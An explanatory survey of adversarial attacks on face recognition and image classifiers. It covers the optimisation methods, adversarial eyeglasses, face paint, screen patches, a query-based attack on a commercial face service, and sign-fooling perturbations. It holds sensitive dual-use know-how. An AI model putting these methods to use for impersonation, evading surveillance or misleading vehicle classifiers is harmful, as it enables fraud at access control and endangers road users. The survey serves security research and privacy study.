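# Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition, Image Classification and Speech Recognition: A Comparison

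## What an adversarial example is and how the three recognisers work

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong, though people would still judge it correctly. Three demonstrations are often cited. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition model identify the wearer as someone else. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier classified it as a different sign. Carlini and Wagner made recordings that differed very little from the originals but that a speech recogniser transcribed as whatever text they chose, an attack the US standards agency NIST (2025) includes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

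All three recognisers use neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. In face and speech recognition, the network is only one stage of the system, and the other stages affect what an attacker has to get past.

### The three recognisers

The image classifier is the simplest of the three. It receives a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three in a colour image), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. The network passes the list through layers of arithmetic. A final step, the softmax, converts the results into one probability per label, and the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a picture might get 0.9 for "stop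 sign", 0.04 for "speed limit" and the remaining 0.06 spread over the other labels. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

In face recognition, a detector first finds the face in the picture. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts and rotates the image until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a rise in the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known model, from 98.87% to 99.63% with alignment, which means about two thirds fewer errors. After alignment, the network reduces the face to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers also called an embedding. Training places the vectors for photographs of the same person close together and those for different people far apart.

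da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critique of the technology, gives the sizes for a current system. A surveillance picture of about 2 million pixel values yields five landmarks and an aligned face of 12,544 pixels (112 by 112). The network turns that into 512 numbers, and a comparison with another face's 512 numbers produces a single similarity score.

How a system uses the similarity score depends on the task. In verification, which is one-to-one, a phone, for example, compares the new face with its owner's stored vector and unlocks if the similarity clears a threshold. In identification, which is one-to-many, the system compares the face with everyone in a database and looks for the best match. Computing a vector is much slower than comparing two, so storing vectors in advance saves time. *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on encrypted face matching, reports 1.21 seconds per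 image to detect and align the face and compute its vector with one model, against more than 800 comparisons a second afterwards.

A laxer threshold makes the system accept more strangers (false matches), and a stricter one makes it reject the right person more often (false non-matches). According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, NIST scores algorithms on both kinds of error. Because of the threshold, an attacker who wants to pass as somebody else may fail even if that person is the nearest match.

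Some face recognisers work like ordinary image classifiers, with people as the labels, instead of comparing vectors. They assign each person a probability and return the person with the highest one. An operator can also require that probability to exceed a minimum. Sharif and colleagues attacked models of this kind, the largest of which covered 2,622 celebrities.

A speech recogniser has the most processing steps of the three, and it outputs text of any length, whereas the other two output a label or a match. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. The microphone delivers a waveform, a long series of air pressure measurements. The system picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters out the high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long. For each frame, a signal-processing formula calculates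 the energy at each frequency and weights the frequencies roughly as the human ear does. This formula is written by engineers, not learned in training. Image classifiers have no such stage, since they almost always work on raw pixels. The speech recogniser's network then gives, for each frame, a probability for each letter and for a blank.

That leaves a table of letters against time, which still has to be turned into text. When somebody says "lock", the letters may come out as "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk", depending on the speaker's speed and accent. Merging the repeats and dropping the dashes would give "loock" and "lokk", so the last stage, decoding, has to do more than that. Decoders commonly use a beam search, which follows several candidate strings at once and weighs them against the words in a dictionary. This produces a likely transcription, but not necessarily the most likely one. Many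 newer systems predict tokens (whole words or fragments of words) instead of letters, but they also compute probabilities from the sound and decode them into text. An attacker who wants the system to output a particular sentence has to shift a whole series of these probabilities, in the right order.

### The optimisation problem

Write *x* for the original input, *f* for the model and *t* for the answer that the attacker wants. The perturbation δ is the change that the attacker adds to *x* (some papers write *r*). The usual attack looks for the δ that minimises

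loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*) + *c* · ‖δ‖

while every value in *x* + δ stays within the range that a valid image or recording can have.

The loss is the same kind used in training. It is close to zero when the model's output agrees with *t* and grows as the two diverge. The second term, ‖δ‖, is the size of the perturbation, and the constant *c* sets how much that size counts relative to the loss. A larger *c* gives a fainter perturbation, which people are less likely to notice but which is also less likely to work. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker replaces *t* with the correct answer and maximises the loss, still with a limit or a penalty on the perturbation's size.

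The formula comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted to find the smallest perturbation that makes the model give the label *t*. Finding it exactly is generally hard, so they solved the version with the penalty instead, trying different values of *c* until they had a small perturbation that still changed the label. Sharif and colleagues start from nearly the same expression for faces, as do Abdullah and colleagues for speech.

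The condition on the range is necessary because a pixel cannot be brighter than white, and an optimiser does not enforce that limit by default. One remedy is to cut off the excess after every step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that this disrupts more elaborate optimisers, because it changes the input without the optimiser accounting for the change. One alternative they investigate is to rewrite each pixel in terms of a new variable that can take any value while the pixel stays within bounds.

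The gradient makes the problem solvable in practice. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per pixel, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that pixel's value increases very slightly. Gradient descent changes all the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

Training a network uses the same procedure, except that it adjusts the parameters instead of the pixels. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, and it can do this for the input as well as for the parameters. It only requires the model to be differentiable, meaning roughly that a tiny change in the input produces a tiny change in the output whose size one can calculate. As Sharif and colleagues note, a deep network has this property because its training depends on it. A developer therefore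 cannot simply leave it out. In speech recognition, the gradient also has to pass back through the hand-written formula before it reaches the waveform.

### Measuring the perturbation

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, list the usual ways to measure ‖δ‖ for images. One is the largest change to any single pixel, which papers write as L∞. Another is the Euclidean length, L2: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the root. (A further measure, L0, just counts the pixels that changed.)

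Two changes to an image can have the same Euclidean length and look very different. In a digit image of 784 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a largest change of 0.01 and a Euclidean length of 0.28, and the picture would look untouched. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives the same Euclidean length, but the largest change is 28 times as big and the picture would have a spot on it.

Whether a perturbation fools a model depends far more on its direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the entire brightness range, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0% on the models they were made for. On photographs, the average distortion over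 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper "ostrich".

These measures suit an attacker who edits a file. They fit glasses and stickers rather badly, because the attacker then changes a small area as strongly as the printer allows and leaves the rest alone. To account for this in the optimisation problem, Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, suggest fixing every background pixel at its original value so that only the object can change.

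### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. Most of the work on the eyeglass frames used white-box attacks. Outsiders seldom have such access to a commercial product. The main reason to study white-box attacks anyway, according to NIST, is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

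In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most see the model's outputs, for example by playing sounds to a voice assistant and watching how it responds. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trying many small changes. The attack is harder if the system returns only its final answer. The attacker can also build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target. Biggio and Roli object that "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what sort of pictures it was trained on.

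A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong answer. The attack on the stop sign was targeted because the classifier had to report one particular other sign. In face recognition, a targeted attack is called impersonation (being recognised as a chosen other person), and an untargeted attack is called dodging (not being recognised as oneself), or "obfuscation" in Kilany and Mahfouz. In a targeted attack on speech recognition, the attacker usually chooses the entire sentence that the recogniser should output.

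The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, so interpreting it requires knowing what counts as an attempt and what the goal is. Eykholt and colleagues report success in 100% of their laboratory images of the stop sign and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving vehicle. The share of drives past the sign on which a car would have misread it could be higher or lower than 84.8%, depending on how the car combined the frames. The goal can also be a low bar. For example, an untargeted attack on a speech recogniser could count as a success if it made the recogniser get a single word wrong.

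These terms all apply to a model that has already been trained. Tampering with the training data, for example to plant a hidden trigger that causes errors later, is called poisoning. Sharif and colleagues exclude poisoning from their threat model, and the following sections do not cover it.

### Where the idea came from

People were evading classifiers well before anyone attacked deep networks. Biggio and Roli date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past filters with a few well-chosen changes to the wording that left the message readable. Lowd and Meek did the same soon afterwards. Those filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word, so the words to change first were those with the largest weights. Many researchers expected nonlinear filters to hold up better. A detector for malicious PDF files seemed to confirm this in 2013, when the most aggressive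 attack its designers could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files.

This attack suited linear filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) instead followed the gradient of the detector's score, within a fixed limit on the total change. They first made a classifier misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7, and then turned to PDF malware. Their detectors counted keywords in a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file. A linear detector almost always missed the malware after five to ten additions. Attackers who did not know the detector did only slightly worse when they trained a surrogate model on 100 files it had labelled.

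Neural networks at first seemed much harder to attack, mainly because their score was flat over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stopped almost at once. The attack worked again after adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones.

Szegedy and colleagues independently arrived at a gradient-based method while studying a different question. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, but the altered images looked the same as the originals. The team called these images "adversarial examples".

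The two starting points lead to different attacks. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the change and pushed the score as far as possible within it, reasoning that an input that barely crosses the boundary fails as soon as the operator adjusts the threshold. Biggio and Roli later called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. In their view, the smallest perturbation is useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a security test should measure how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. Their argument seems right for glasses, stickers and sounds in a room, because any change in the light, viewing angle or background noise can make an attack fail if it only barely works.

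## Attacks on face recognition: avoiding recognition and passing as someone else

An attacker standing in front of a camera can change what they wear on their face, but they cannot edit the picture and usually cannot control the light, the lens or how the software processes the image. Most of the research in this section is about making the optimisation described above work under these conditions, using glasses, make-up or a phone screen.

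### Two goals and their losses

Sharif and colleagues defined dodging (being taken for anyone but oneself) and impersonation (being taken for one particular other person) for a system that picks one person from a fixed list. Their loss for a person is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that person. The loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. With *s* for the attacker's own identity and *t* for the target, the two problems are:

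impersonation: minimise −log *p*ₜ(*x* + δ)

dodging: maximise −log *p*ₛ(*x* + δ)

Impersonation is usually harder than dodging, because a dodger only needs the model to rate any other person as more likely, while an impersonator needs it to rate one chosen person above everybody else. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) tested ordinary glasses with no optimisation. They pasted realistic frames onto test photos and ran them through a model that could recognise 143 people. The model misidentified the wearer in 26.87% of cases, but it named a target picked at random beforehand in less than 0.01%.

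Impersonation may be harder still when a model recognizes more people. In the 2016 experiments, glasses added digitally to photos succeeded in every impersonation attempt on models of 10 and 143 people, but in only 91.67% of attempts on a model of 2,622. Sharif and colleagues suspect that other people's faces lie "between" some attackers and their targets, so the perturbation has to cross several classification boundaries.

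### When the system compares two faces

A phone that checks its owner's face has no list to choose from and only compares two vectors. Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognisers, give the matching losses. Let *v* be the function that turns a photo into a vector, and *d* the distance between two vectors, here one minus their cosine similarity (which is 1 when they point the same way). With *x*ₛ for a stored photo of the attacker and *x*ₜ for one of the target:

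dodging: maximise *d*(*v*(*x* + δ), *v*(*x*ₛ))

impersonation: minimise *d*(*v*(*x* + δ), *v*(*x*ₜ))

With a threshold, a dodger no longer needs to resemble anybody else and only has to fall short of the threshold when compared with their own stored photo. An impersonator no longer has to match the target better than anyone else on a list. They only have to meet the threshold for the target's photo, even if their vector stays closer to their own. A strict threshold therefore makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Tong and colleagues set theirs so that one in a thousand pairs of strangers would match.

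Searching a database for the best match combines the two cases. Cohen and Sharif attacked such systems in *Accessorize in the Dark*. Their dodging loss lowers the similarity to the attacker's own photo while raising the similarity to whichever other person is currently closest. For impersonation, they also lower the similarity to everyone whose similarity comes within 0.2 of the target's. That leaves a margin, so the attack can still work if printing and photographing the glasses weakens it.

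*FACESEC* compares list-based systems with systems that compare two vectors, using patterns pasted in digitally. An attacker who knew nothing about the model and built the glasses on surrogates dodged a list-based version of FaceNet in 13% of attempts and a vector-comparing version in 54%. For another network, VGGFace, the figures were 23% and 79%. Tong and colleagues conclude that systems comparing vectors are more vulnerable. This seems too general, because the order reversed with faint noise over the whole image (for FaceNet, 83% list-based against 55% vector-comparing), and the two designs were tested with different photos and different surrogates.

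They also tested what an attacker could do with only the training photos or only the architecture. Against the list-based FaceNet, glasses worked in 16% of attempts with the photos and in 90% with the architecture. The surrogates probably started from the same published parameters as the target, though, in which case "architecture" would include much more than the network's layout.

### From a picture file to a pair of glasses

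Sharif and colleagues' 2016 attack on list-based models is still the reference point for physical attacks on face recognition. They began with a published 39-layer network that recognised 2,622 celebrities. None of the researchers was on that list, so the network would have misidentified them even without an attack. They therefore reused most of its layers to train two new models, one for ten people (five from the laboratory and five celebrities) and one for 143 (three of the researchers and 140 celebrities). With about 40 training photos per person, the models correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75% of unseen photos, respectively.

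"Accessorize to a Crime" first tests an attack that can change any pixel of the face in an image file. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with changes averaging 1.7 levels on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, which nobody could reproduce precisely on their skin. The paper then measures the error introduced by printing and scanning a perturbation. This error averaged 22.9 levels, with a standard deviation of 38.22. Printing and scanning thus altered the colours about thirteen times as much as the attack did, and very little of the perturbation would have been left.

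The glasses cover only about 6.5% of the aligned image, some 3,300 pixels, but the attack can use any colour at full strength within that area. People also wear glasses for ordinary reasons, so if the system fails to recognise a wearer, the wearer can plausibly blame the system.

The optimisation starts with frames in one solid colour, draws them onto a photo of the attacker, and adjusts the colours by gradient descent for up to 300 rounds. In each round the program shifts the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, because real glasses never sit in exactly the same place. (This is a simple case of expectation over transformation, which the next section explains.)

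A pattern that works on one photo may fail on another if the wearer's head has moved slightly. The researchers therefore summed the loss over a set *X* of photos of the attacker and looked for a single pattern that lowers the total.

Sharp jumps in colour between neighbouring pixels are another weakness, because a camera is unlikely to capture them accurately. They also look unnatural. The total variation of the pattern measures them:

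TV(δ) = Σ √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

The sum runs over all pixels, and each term compares a pixel with the neighbours below it and to its right. A single-colour frame scores zero, and a fine checkerboard scores very high.

Finally, a printer cannot produce every colour that a file can contain. The team printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours that came out to 30 representative ones, the set *P*. The non-printability score of a pixel with colour *q* is the product of its distances to all of them:

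NPS(*q*) = ∏ |*q* − *p*|, over all *p* in *P*

Because the distances are multiplied, a pixel's score is close to zero if its colour is near any one printable colour. The score of the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. Printers also shift the colours they can produce, so the team recorded the shifts and corrected for them before printing.

The complete problem for impersonation is then to minimise

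Σ loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *t*) + κ₁ · TV(δ) + κ₂ · NPS(δ)

with the sum over all photos *x* in *X*, and constants κ₁ and κ₂ that set how much smoothness and printability count. For dodging, the negative loss for the attacker's own identity takes the place of the first term. The penalty on the size of the perturbation, which the general formula in the previous section included, has disappeared. The shape of the frames limits the change instead. A full run took about four and a half hours on a laptop, and printing one pair cost about 22 cents.

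### What happened when the researchers wore them

Three of the authors wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photos, and the success rate is the share of those photos that the model misclassified as intended.

On the 143-person model, all three dodged recognition in every photo. On the ten-person model, the rates were 100%, 97.22% and 80%. The first author had the 80% rate, which he reached using larger frames that covered 10% of the image. With the normal frames, he did not dodge recognition in any photo. He was the only person who wore glasses in that model's training photos, and the researchers suspect that the model had come to associate glasses with him.

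The success of impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. The last column below counts only photos in which the target's probability also exceeded a threshold, as an operator might require.

| Model | Wearer | Target | Recognised as target | Also above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Second author | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
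| 10 people | First author (larger frames) | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

With the thresholds set at 0.85 for the small model and 0.90 for the large one, both models still accepted about 92% of genuine photos. Sharif and colleagues remark that success in one attempt out of six might be enough against a door that allows unlimited tries, but neither of those two pairs ever succeeded with the threshold in place.

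These figures rest on three wearers and six pairs. The photos within a session show the same person in the same glasses under the same lamp, so 40 of them provide much less evidence than 40 independent attempts would. The second author's target on the small model was the first author, so the association between the first author and glasses may also have helped the second author. The comparison photos showed the subjects without the printed frames, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing any glasses. The 26.87% from 2019 suggests that the effect of wearing any glasses can be considerable for dodging, but that effect can hardly explain the successful impersonations of Malkovich and Daly.

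### A service that returns only names and scores

The same paper includes a test on Face++, a commercial recognition service. The researchers uploaded the training photos of the ten people, and the service then returned its top three matches for any picture, with confidence scores. Randomly coloured glasses immediately achieved dodging on several images, so the researchers concentrated on impersonation.

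The attack had no access to gradients, so it used particle swarm optimisation, trying 25 patterns at once and moving each towards its own best version so far and the best version of any pattern so far. The search minimised the target's rank multiplied by the ratio of the top score to the target's score, which reaches its minimum of 1 when the target ranks first. If the target was not among the three guesses, this number could not be calculated, so the search aimed at someone who was among them and continued from there.

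All four pairs succeeded in all three runs, taking 25 to 134 queries on average. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so a limit on queries would have to be very low to stop such an attack. The glasses existed only in the image files. The result for the easiest pair may also be little evidence of how well the search works, since an average of 25 queries is just one round of 25 random patterns. The target in that pair was again the first author, the one who wore glasses in the training photos.

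An attacker can also target face detection, the stage before recognition, because the system can't compare a face it hasn't detected. In another digital experiment, Sharif and colleagues attacked the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used, which rejects a region as soon as it fails one of a series of simple tests. Changing the face pixels hid 19 of 20 faces, but the changes were often visible. After they added accessories such as a wig, a winter hat and glasses to the pictures, much smaller changes hid all 20.

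### Frames that look like real frames

Penalising total variation makes a pattern smooth, but a smooth pattern does not necessarily look like real glasses. There is no formula for that resemblance, so the 2019 paper used examples instead. Sharif and colleagues collected 8,340 usable pictures of glasses from the web and transferred their colours and textures to one fixed frame shape. They then trained two networks against each other. A generator turned 25 random numbers into a frame pattern, and a discriminator learned to distinguish generated patterns from real ones. They trained the generator to fool the discriminator and the face recogniser at the same time, with a quarter of the weight on looking real.

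In an online study, 301 people judged whether flat pictures of patterns were real or computer-made. They marked real patterns as real 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the generator's patterns and 31% for those from the 2016 method (34% for the versions made for printing). Because participants saw flat pictures on a screen rather than a person wearing the glasses at an airport, the study supports a ranking of the methods more than a claim that a guard would notice nothing unusual.

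In the physical tests, three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of four models, two of which used a different architecture. The team had retrained all four models on photos with ordinary glasses added, which removes much of the doubt about the earlier dodging results. The wearers also moved their heads further than in 2016. Dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the older method. Impersonation succeeded in about 70%, compared with 31%.

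The 70% impersonation figure overstates how easy it would be to imitate a randomly chosen target, because the researchers drew another target at random whenever one did not work. The twelve reported pairs took 22 targets in all, and one pair took four. The older method was then tested on the targets where the newer one had done best, which favours the newer one. Requiring a confident match also lowers the average over all twelve pairs to about 37%, and in four pairs no frame cleared the threshold.

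Changes in lighting made the attack less successful if the attacker did not account for them. The team used a dimmable lamp to vary the brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, and included a model of how the printed colours change with the light in the optimisation. Dodging then succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. Without the lighting model, one wearer's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. Turning or tilting the head by ten degrees roughly halved the odds of success on one architecture, but an upward or downward tilt helped on the other.

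The generator can also produce glasses for people it has never seen. After training on 100 faces, it produced ten pairs that let 92% to 94% of the other people dodge the 143-person models, provided that each person chose the right pair. The researchers tested this only on image files. If it also works with physical glasses, an attacker would not need to design a new pair for each wearer.

### Hats, make-up and infrared cameras

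Glasses offer little area for an adversarial pattern, and in much of the later work researchers have tried to find more. In their survey *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) trace the development from glasses to stickers on hats, eye shadow, patterned fabric masks, textured 3D prints worn on the face, and light from a projector. Each of these has its own difficulty. Cloth cannot hold fine detail, for example, so Tong and colleagues optimised a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours for their face masks. The masks nevertheless generalised better than glasses. When one pattern had to work for 20 different faces, masks avoided recognition in 56% to 91% of digital attempts, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 62% for glasses.

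Access control systems use near-infrared cameras because they work in the dark and are barely affected by changes in room light. These cameras also looked like a possible defence against attacks, since their images have one channel instead of three, which gives an attacker less to vary. Cohen and Sharif tested whether this helps on systems that match an infrared picture against ordinary photos. They printed a grey scale, photographed it in infrared, and found that only levels from 40 to 180 (out of 0 to 255) appeared in the photograph. Their non-printability score therefore only penalises values outside that range, which makes it much simpler than the one from 2016.

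Printed glasses let wearers avoid recognition by these infrared systems in 98.33% of physical attempts and pass as someone else in 77.77%. Against a model trained to withstand patches on the face, impersonation fell to 36.66%, but wearers still avoided recognition in 96.66% of attempts. Infrared therefore gave no real protection, and the training helped mainly against impersonation, the harder of the two goals.

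### Phone screens and generated patches

Printing a pattern reduces its colour accuracy, and displaying it on a screen avoids this. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) display the pattern on a smartphone that the user holds near their mouth. Their method, DiPA, optimises a patch on three public face recognition models together to lower the similarity between the patched and unpatched face. It relies on the patch transferring to a commercial camera whose software they could not inspect.

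Five volunteers each tried five patches per method, five times per patch, for a total of 125 trials per method. DiPA prevented recognition in 48% of trials, and a version with the total variation term, which makes patches smoother, did so in 56%. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%. The researchers had expected a screen to make the smoothness term unnecessary. The smoother patches did slightly better, but the difference of ten trials out of 125 could be chance, whereas the advantage over the earlier attacks is too large for that. A phone in front of the mouth also hides part of the face. The researchers address this only briefly, noting that the camera still recognised people behind a black, white or randomly patterned screen.

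Most of these methods run a new optimisation for every attacker and target. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, train a network once, after which it immediately produces a patch from a photo of the attacker and one of the target. They attack re-identification, where a system looks for the same person in images from other cameras. One part of the loss pulls the vector towards the target's, and another pushes it away from the attacker's.

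On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, 27% of the patches achieved impersonation against FaceNet. The paper lists 9.1% for adversarial glasses and 4.7% for a sticker on a hat. An impersonation counted as successful if the similarity to the target exceeded a threshold, even if the face still matched the attacker better. On average, the patch raised the similarity to the target from 18% to 48%, but the similarity to the attacker's own photos only fell from 75% to 69%. If both people were in the database, a search for the best match would usually still have found the attacker. The same paper reports a much larger effect for dodging, a fall in retrieval precision from 90% to 0.4%, but on whole-body pictures of pedestrians. The researchers pasted all the patches in digitally.

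### Dodging as privacy protection

A user who dodges recognition at a locked door stays outside. People whom cameras identify without their consent have more reason to dodge, and much of the literature presents the same techniques as protection for them. According to Wei and colleagues, the altered face should look natural and match neither the person nor anyone else, and the picture should remain usable for purposes such as reading facial expressions.

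By that standard, some dodging attacks that are counted as successes are failures. If a system identifies the wearer as a stranger, the stranger may have to account for the wearer's movements. A system that always matches a face to someone on its list cannot produce the right outcome, whatever the wearer does. Dodging can also require more successes than impersonation. An impersonator at a door may need to succeed only once, whereas someone who wants to cross a city unrecognised has to evade every camera, usually without knowing which models are behind them.

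Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, designed face paint for this purpose. They allowed only stripes or chevrons, to keep the paint simple enough to apply by hand, and optimised their width, angle and colours. Each pattern had to work on all faces, and they selected patterns that also worked on models other than the one used for optimisation. Painting took five to ten minutes.

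They tested the patterns on ten models, first in simulation and then on 20 volunteers, with 1,120 photos in five poses and at two distances. In the simulation, an image generator painted the patterns onto existing portraits, and the best pattern cut the models' average accuracy to 26.2%. On real faces, the same pattern cut it from 99.5% to 80.2%. A random pattern lowered it to 94.9%, so the optimisation accounts for roughly 15 points of the 19-point drop. One version of FaceNet recognised only 48.7% of the painted faces, while the three models with the newer transformer architecture all stayed above 90%.

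The simulation greatly overestimated how well the three patterns work, but it ranked them in the right order, so it is useful for choosing among them. However, the test was easy for the models, with good photos taken on the same day in steady light. The paint moved the similarity scores noticeably towards the threshold but did not always push them past it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect where thresholds are stricter, as in searches through very large databases, though they did not test such a search. They also mention that several volunteers could not unlock their own phones while painted.

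At 80.2% accuracy, a face recognition system could still identify most people after they passed a few cameras. The researchers see the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. They do not promise anonymity, and say that covering the face is a simpler and more effective way to achieve it.

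## Physical objects that image classifiers mislabel

Like the patterns on adversarial glasses, a pattern on any other object has to work after it is printed and in more than one photo. In the first tests with glasses, the wearers stood at a fixed distance and moved their heads only slightly. But as a car approaches a road sign, the sign grows in the picture and the angle and light change. In 2017 researchers still disagreed about whether any perturbation could make a classifier mislabel a sign throughout the approach.

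### Photographs of printed pictures

The simplest physical test is to photograph a printout. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered photos from ImageNet, a large standard collection, to mislead a classifier called Inception v3. They took no steps to make the changes survive printing and photographing. They printed the altered photos on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. A program then used markers in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out the pictures at their original size.

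They compared several ways of computing a perturbation. The "fast" method calculates the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss for the correct label. An iterative method uses gradient descent, in many small steps, to move towards the label with the lowest probability. With shifts of up to 16 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, and about a hundred random pictures per test, the classifier's accuracy was:

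| Method | Altered files | Photos of altered printouts | Photos of unaltered printouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The iterative attack worked on almost every digital image but lost most of its effect when the images were printed and photographed. This process restored the correct label for 72.2% of the pictures that had fooled the classifier, compared with 12.5% for the fast method. The iterative attack's figure rose to 87.5% among pictures selected because the attack had succeeded with high confidence on the digital versions. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values that the camera does not preserve. In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression removed up to 80% or 90% of the iterative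 ones.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats this set-up with a newer phone. Standard attacks failed because the printing distortions destroyed the perturbations. When the optimisation used the classifier's predictions on the photographed printouts, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, again with pixel values changed by at most 16 levels. The same perturbations worked poorly when the classifier received the image files directly, so success on a file does not reliably predict success on paper. In the 2016 test, the phone pointed roughly straight at the page and automatic cropping removed most of the remaining differences in position and size, but nobody aligns and crops the view like this for a car.

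### The objection from a moving car

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested how viewing distance affects attacks on printed signs. They altered photos of stop signs with three standard attacks on YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, and printed the signs on A4 paper. From half a metre away, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. From one and a half metres, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack's fine pattern made almost no difference.

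The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. The researchers argued that a car taking a majority vote over the frames would therefore still recognise the sign. They wrote that adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could construct ones that work under most viewing conditions.

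The A4 test is weaker evidence than the drive, since YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the larger distance. Greater distance did not always weaken an attack. One coarser pattern, made for a sign classifier, reduced YOLO's detection rate to 70% of the normal rate at half a metre and to 23% at one and a half metres. Each pattern seems to work best at a particular distance. The most important limitation is that none of the three attacks took distance into account when computing the perturbation. The experiments showed that existing attacks failed on the road, but Lu and colleagues explicitly left open whether better ones could succeed.

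### Expectation over transformation

The answer came in the same month from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. A standard targeted attack minimises −log *p*ₜ(*x* + δ), the loss for the target label *t* on one altered picture. In a physical attack, however, the model never receives *x* + δ. It receives *g*(*x* + δ), where *g* stands for everything that happens on the way, such as a rotation, a change of size, dimmer light or camera noise. The attacker cannot know which *g* will occur but can describe the plausible ones as a probability distribution *G*, and then minimise the average loss over all of them:

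E[ −log *p*ₜ(*g*(*x* + δ)) ] + *c* · E[ *d*(*g*(*x* + δ), *g*(*x*)) ], with *g* drawn from *G*

E is the expectation, or average, over *G*, and gives the method its name. The second term, which replaces the size of the perturbation, measures how different the altered and original objects look after the transformation, because that is all an onlooker sees. For *d*, Athalye's team used a colour distance that roughly matches human perception.

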